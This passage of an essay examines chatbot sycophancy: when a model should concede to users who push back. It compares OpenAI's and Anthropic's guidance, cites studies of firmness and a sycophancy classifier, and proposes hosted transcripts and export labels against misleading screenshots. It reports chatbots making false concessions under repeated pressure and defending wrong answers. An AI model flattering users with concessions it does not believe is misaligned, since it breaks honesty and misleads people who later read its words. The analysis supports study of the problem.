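*OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes a passage that comes close to a policy on when to yield. The passage criticises both a model that "optimizes for immediate approval" and one that "privately decides what someone 'really' wants". The model should instead consider how the user might respond to relevant information or a chance to think again. OpenAI's example is somebody who might regret sending an angry email. This works well for the sincere user, who on reflection would want to know that the 4% was out of date. It does much less about the campaigner, who may reflect carefully and still want the misleading quotation, because the test is based on what the user would want, not on what the people misled by the quotation would want.

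The Spec also ranks instructions by who gives them. The October 2025 version puts OpenAI's own rules above developers' instructions, and developers' instructions above users' (OpenAI, 2025). The ranking applies only to instructions. The model should normally follow an instruction such as "Answer yes or no", but the user's rank has no bearing on whether a claim such as "You're wrong" is true. People who press a chatbot often send both in one message, so the model obeys the instruction about format, and the user publishes the answer as the model's belief. The model's own earlier messages have no authority in this scheme, so a concession in one reply shouldn't commit it to anything in the next.

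That version also included an instruction not to change position merely to agree with a user. The Decoder's *OpenAI is thinking about a grown up mode* quotes an earlier wording of this instruction, in which the model should act like "a firm sounding board". The changes of August 2026 may matter more for confessions. OpenAI's *Model Release Notes* (2026) describes new guidance on false or unsupported premises and a new section called "Be clear about capabilities and limits". Heaton's reference to an OpenAI employee was an unsupported premise, and a chatbot normally can't report how many users it has.

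Mowshowitz complains that many of the new examples in the Spec have obvious answers and don't teach the model what to do in difficult cases. A useful example of yielding would resemble Sanders's objection, where the user has a fair point that supports only part of the conclusion.

Anthropic's equivalent document, *Claude's Constitution* (Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues, 2026), relies less on rules and generally favours cultivating judgement. But it says that firm rules make sense in some circumstances, including when a lack of commitments "would create exploitable incentives for manipulation". Yielding to insistence creates such an incentive, because if the fifth push sometimes works, everyone who wants a quotation has a reason to push five times. By Anthropic's criterion, "repetition alone never changes the answer" is a good candidate for a firm rule.

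The constitution discusses sycophancy mainly as a failure to look after the user, and Claude should avoid it where it "isn't in the person's genuine interest". A false concession may serve the campaigner's interests, so this alone might not rule it out. Anthropic's separate requirement of honesty does, because it applies whoever benefits. On contested political questions, Claude should by default not volunteer an opinion and may decline to give one when asked, which is a mild version of the no-opinion policy.

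In one passage, Askell and colleagues treat Claude's replies as policies. Because Claude usually can't verify who is writing, they ask it to imagine everyone who might plausibly send a particular message and choose the response that would work best for all of them. They are concerned with dangerous requests, some of which Claude should refuse even if only one sender in a million would misuse the answer. A misleading screenshot usually does far less damage than a weapon, so when Claude is deciding whether to yield, the same reasoning supports careful wording but not treating every user who objects as a propagandist.

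Neither company deals specifically with people who see a chatbot's answer second-hand. Askell and colleagues tell Claude to consider people other than those it works for, but the parties they list, such as the other side in a negotiation, are already in the conversation. OpenAI came closer in 2025, when it cited damaging information about a person "that may get amplified through social media" as an example of an error. The 2026 version lists "third-party manipulation" as a risk, but this refers to outsiders who feed instructions to the model, not to a user who misleads outsiders with the model's words. General duties partly cover the omission, since OpenAI's value of care extends to everyone affected, but they don't specify whether a model should put its reservation in the same sentence or the next one.

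### Objections to a firmer chatbot

A user could fairly complain that other people's misuse of screenshots is no reason to give her a worse answer. Somebody deciding whether to move an elderly parent into a care home doesn't want replies as guarded as a press release. Askell and colleagues would sympathise, since they write that unhelpfulness is never "trivially 'safe'".

In most cases, the interests of the user and of later readers don't conflict. A chatbot that gives in under pressure serves the user badly, because it replaces its best estimate with her own opinion. If she is about to act on that opinion, she needs to hear the chatbot's reservation more than any stranger does. The conflicts that do arise concern style, such as whether to add a qualifying clause when someone wants a quick yes. There, a chatbot should normally leave the clause out and accept the small risk of a misleading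 quotation. It should also write one-sided speeches and comic apologies for people who ask for them. Refusing would inconvenience many users to frustrate a few, and anyone who misattributes an apology is responsible for correcting the error.

A more worrying objection is that a firm chatbot entrenches its own mistakes. Every copy of a model has had the same training, so when the shopkeeper's customers ask about the 4%, they may all hear the same mistake and the same defence of it. Lee found that one way of making Qwen3-4B firmer had this effect, leaving the model stubborn but no more accurate. The share of right answers it gave up fell from 6.1% to zero, but the share of wrong answers it corrected also fell, from 13.8% to 1.5%.

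Companies could produce the same result by accident if they reward firmness without checking the facts. Willison (2026) quotes Anthropic's description of an automatic classifier that measures sycophancy in requests for personal guidance by checking whether Claude pushes back, maintains its positions when challenged, gives praise in proportion to merit and speaks frankly. It found sycophancy in 9% of these conversations, rising to 25% for relationships and 38% for spirituality. Anthropic later reported that Claude Opus 4.7's rate in relationship guidance was half its predecessor's. That is probably an improvement, but the classifier as described would also score a model favorably for defending bad advice when challenged.

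Firmness and openness to correction don't have to trade off one for one. Lee's adjustment worked on answers given without any reasoning. When the same model could write longer replies, it corrected many more wrong answers, and on a set of school science questions it gave up no more right ones. So a company can ask for more checking instead of more resistance. It could also have the chatbot say what would change its answer, such as a later report from the town, so that a user who is right knows what to look for.

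When the shopkeeper's conversation ends, her correction normally disappears with it, and the model keeps giving everybody else the old figure. A chatbot that rarely backs down therefore needs a way for people to report errors to somebody who can fix them. There is also a danger that people will defer to a machine that never seems to lose an argument, which is a good reason for it to be firm only where there is evidence and to present opinions as opinions from the start.

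The last objection is that if chatbots concede less often, their remaining false concessions will be worse, because people will take a rare concession more seriously.

This is correct for each false concession, but the chatbot will make fewer of them. In the earlier example, a chatbot that conceded 90% of true claims and 30% of false ones moved an undecided reader to 75% confidence in the claim. If training cut the 30% to 3%, its concession should move that reader to 97%. But if one person pressed each of 1,000 false claims once, the chatbot would concede 30 of them instead of 300, so far fewer readers would be misled.

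The calculation looks worse for famous claims, because when hundreds of people try, somebody will probably get even the firmer chatbot to agree. Readers who know its reputation will then take that one success as strong evidence. So the objection holds for exactly the claims that many people want a chatbot to endorse, and better training can't fully answer it while thousands keep trying. Readers need to know how the user got the concession.

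### Records, labels and rules for quoting

The simplest remedy is a link to the whole conversation, hosted by the company that runs the chatbot. This is better than a transcript the user supplies, because developers using OpenAI's models or Claude can write the model's earlier replies themselves. A transcript from their own software may therefore include replies that no model wrote. A hosted page from the ordinary app would rule this out.

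Even a complete transcript can mislead, because ChatGPT, according to OpenAI, drops some of the history in a very long conversation, favouring newer and more relevant text, and the user may not notice. Readers might then see a careful argument near the top and assume that the model took it into account, when it was no longer in the model's input. A good shared page would mark where in the conversation the model's input began. It should also let users black out private details, provided the gaps stay visible, or people with honest reasons for sharing will keep using cropped images.

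Labels could help people who see only an image of a reply. When a user exports a reply, the app could print the model's version, the date, whether stored memory was on, and how many messages the user had sent before it. "Reply 6, memory on" is short enough to fit in a corner and would prompt readers to ask what the user had said earlier. People can crop out a label as easily as an earlier message, but once most genuine exports carried one, a missing label would be a reason for suspicion, like a missing watermark on a banknote.

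Journalists can already print the user's request next to the reply, ask the opposite question in a new chat, and report what a chatbot writes about its maker only if a document or a person confirms it. Asking the opposite question takes a minute. If the reporters who covered Grok's apology had asked it to write a refusal to apologise, they would have learned before publishing that it would write either one on request.

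Courts could adopt a similar rule for the earliest stage of a case. A party who quotes a chatbot's admission would have to attach the conversation that produced it, or explain why that is impossible. This would be easy for an honest plaintiff, who normally has the conversation or got the quotation from someone who does. The plaintiff also wouldn't have to prove the company's intentions before discovery. In Starbuck's case, Judge Adams would at least have known whether the phrase "engineered bias" first appeared in Gemini's reply or in the user's question.

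A conversation attached to a complaint still wouldn't show how many others the same person had started and abandoned. Only the company's logs could show that, and only for accounts it could connect to the same user. A court can order the company to produce those logs, but someone looking at a screenshot can't, and has to allow for the possibility of other attempts.
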